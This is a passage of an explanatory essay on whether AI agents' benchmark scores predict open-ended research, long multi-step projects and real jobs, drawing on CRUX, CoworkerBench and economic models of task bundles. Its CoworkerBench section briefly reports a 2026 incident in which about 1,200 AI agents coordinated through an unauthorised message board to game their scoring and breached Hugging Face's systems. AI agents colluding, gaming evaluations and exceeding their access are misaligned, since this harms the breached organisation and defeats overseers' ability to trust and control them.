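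METR's November tests included two tasks of this harder kind. In one, models designed new tests of AI abilities, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes a more demanding experiment. Agents received the central question of each of two unpublished research papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The papers' authors then graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the graders rejected both of the agents' papers.

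Two papers are a small sample. The graders had spent months on their own answers and might have undervalued a different approach. Nobody gave another researcher the same six days, so the experiment doesn't show how far the agents were below human level. Still, it shows that an agent can complete the engineering without answering the research question.

CRUX, the project behind this experiment, had earlier asked an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. According to *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026), the agent succeeded with one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some login details. That task was also long and involved the real world, but it had a clear goal, which suggests that unclear goals are more of an obstacle than messy real-world conditions.

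Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), who run CRUX, describe a "growing chasm" between performance on verifiable and open-ended tasks in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. The research experiment is good evidence of a gap, but showing that the gap is growing would require repeated measurements of both kinds of work, which CRUX has only begun to make.

### Ten steps in a row

Errors compound over long assignments, which is a separate problem from how the tasks are chosen. Suppose a project has ten steps, each depending on the one before, and an agent gets each step right 95% of the time. If its errors are independent, it has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of getting all ten right. To complete the whole project correctly 90% of the time, it would need to get each step right almost 99% of the time.

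Checking the work along the way changes this a great deal. If a step has a probability p of success, a check catches a share c of the errors, and the agent then tries the step once more with the same chance of success, the chance of ending up with a correct step is

p + (1 − p) × c × p

The table applies this to the ten-step project. It assumes that the check never rejects correct work.

| Share of errors caught | Success on each step | Success on all ten |
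|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 60% |
| 13% | 95.6% | 64% |
| 50% | 97.4% | 77% |
| 80% | 98.8% | 89% |
| All | 99.8% | 98% |

In Artificial Analysis' browser test, agents mentioned a limitation in 13% of their flawed attempts. An agent that noticed its own errors no more often than this would gain little from checking its own work. A program that tests each step can catch far more errors, which is one reason agents do well at programming. In open-ended work, someone first has to decide what the check should look for.

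The 60% figure assumes that errors are independent, so it is too low if they tend to occur together. If a single misunderstanding caused every failure, all ten steps would succeed or fail together, and the agent would complete 95% of its projects. Real agents fall somewhere between these two cases. The calculation matters when scores on short tasks are used to predict success on long ones. METR's time horizon and the Remote Labor Index measure whole tasks, so their results already include the compounding of errors and need no further adjustment for it.

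Companies can arrange the work to limit the problem, for instance by having a person check after every third step, but each handover takes time. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026) model production as a sequence of steps that people or AI can do. They find that if AI does the steps before and after a given step, a company may be better off letting it do that step too, even if a person would do it better.

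### A task and a job

Even an agent that could do every task in an occupation might not be able to replace the person who does the job. In *The task is not the job*, a 2026 essay in the newsletter Silicon Continent, the economist Luis Garicano argues that companies hire people for a bundle of tasks. What happens to a job then depends on how cheaply a company can separate the tasks that AI does well from the rest. Garicano, Li and Wu develop the argument as an economic model in *Weak Bundle, Strong Bundle*.

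Travel agents had what Garicano calls a weak bundle. Customers could easily book flights online without an agent, and travel agent employment is now more than 60% below its peak around 2000. The agents who remained moved to more complicated and expensive trips. Their average weekly earnings rose from 87% of the private-sector average in 2000 to 99% in 2025.

An accountant's job combines tasks that are hard to separate. In 2013, Carl Frey and Michael Osborne estimated a 94% chance that accountants' work would be automated. The United States still has 1.6 million accountants and auditors, and the government expects that number to grow by 5% by 2034. It expects the number of bookkeeping and accounting clerks to fall by 6%. Clerks mostly record transactions, while accountants also apply the law to a client's situation and take legal responsibility for an audit.

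Garicano gives several reasons why tasks are hard to separate. Companies often can't tell in advance which requests will be difficult. At a Chinese customer service company that had used its own AI model for two years, a manager said that switching between AI and people for the delicate parts of a conversation would cost too much. Some tasks also make a worker better at others. For example, a radiologist who has talked to the patient reads the scan better.

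Other reasons have little to do with ability. A company can fire a manager or sue an adviser, but it can't do either to an agent. Someone also has to settle disputes that no contract covers, such as when an electrician and a plumber need the same wall on the same day. Garicano thinks people will keep this authority until there are institutions that can hold AI accountable.

The argument is a convincing reason not to treat a benchmark score as a forecast of job losses, but it is weaker support for predicting that most jobs are safe. The government's employment forecast may be wrong, and one accountant could sign off on work that now takes five people. Travel agents show that an occupation can survive, and pay better, while most of the people in it leave. If agents learn to recognise which requests they can't handle, separating those from the rest will also become cheaper.

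### Do general scores predict how agents behave at work?

There is also evidence that scores do carry over. In the CoworkerBench study, Barres and colleagues found a correlation of 0.87 between models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index and the share of checks they passed, leaving out checks on whether they kept confidences. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise together in a perfectly straight line, and 0 means that they show no such relation. A model that does well on general tests is therefore likely to do better than its rivals in a simulated office.

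For keeping confidences, the correlation was only 0.30. Squaring the correlations shows that the index accounts for 9% of the differences between models in keeping confidences, compared with 76% for the other checks. This may be because finding out who has to approve a decision takes general ability, while keeping a secret depends more on how a company has trained its model to behave. *Harder Than the Task* similarly distinguishes between being able to navigate an organisation and respecting its rules. It cites a July 2026 incident in which about 1,200 AI agents coordinated through an unauthorised message board to game how they were scored, and breached the systems of the AI company Hugging Face.

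The difference between the two correlations is less certain than it looks. The study covered 11 models. If each contributed one score, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 0.57 to 0.97 for the other checks and −0.37 to 0.76 for confidences, which overlap. The AI judge was also less reliable at grading confidences, and random grading errors pull a correlation towards zero, so the true correlation for confidences could be well above 0.30.

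Even with a correlation of 0.87, scores can only be used to predict which models will do better, not whether any will be good enough. Hong found that the two models at the top of Epoch's index still fell short of its employee standard.

### A lasting gap or a delay

*"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, an essay by Todd (2026), argues that people confuse being worse at something with improving slowly. Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on work that is hard to check. GPT-5.4 completed none of the legal tasks in Harvey LAB in March, while GPT-6.2 completed about 16% by November. On a benchmark of more than 1,000 philosophical and other conceptual arguments, models' ratings have moved steadily closer to experts' ratings and would match them in the first half of 2028 if the trend continued.

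Some of Todd's evidence has the same limitation as other benchmarks, because someone first had to put the work in a form that could be graded. It is easier to test whether a model can rate an argument than whether it can think of a new one. One measure of "research taste" scores a model by how little computing its experiments need to reach a given result, an amount that a program can measure. Todd also cites rising spending on legal AI and sales of partly AI-written books, but these figures measure demand for the products rather than the quality of the work. Todd accepts that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than other skills.

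The strongest evidence that progress on open-ended work is only delayed comes from work that was judged by people or not set out as a list of tasks. The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than eightfold in about a year, and scores on CoworkerBench more than tripled from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.2 Astra. If open-ended work were beyond the reach of current training methods, neither score should have risen so quickly.

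Compounding errors can also make a temporary gap look permanent. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time completes 11% of ten-step projects. At 90% per step it completes 35%, and at 99% it completes 90%. A low score on long assignments may therefore rise sharply with fairly small improvements in each step, as long as those improvements continue.

The case for a lasting gap is strongest where more ability and more thinking have helped least, as with avoiding the actions that CoworkerBench forbids. The same may be true of choosing a worthwhile research question, but two rejected papers are too few to tell. Kapoor and colleagues plan to repeat their research experiments regularly with newer models. If the papers' authors keep rejecting the results while scores on gradable tasks keep rising, the gap will seem much more likely to last.
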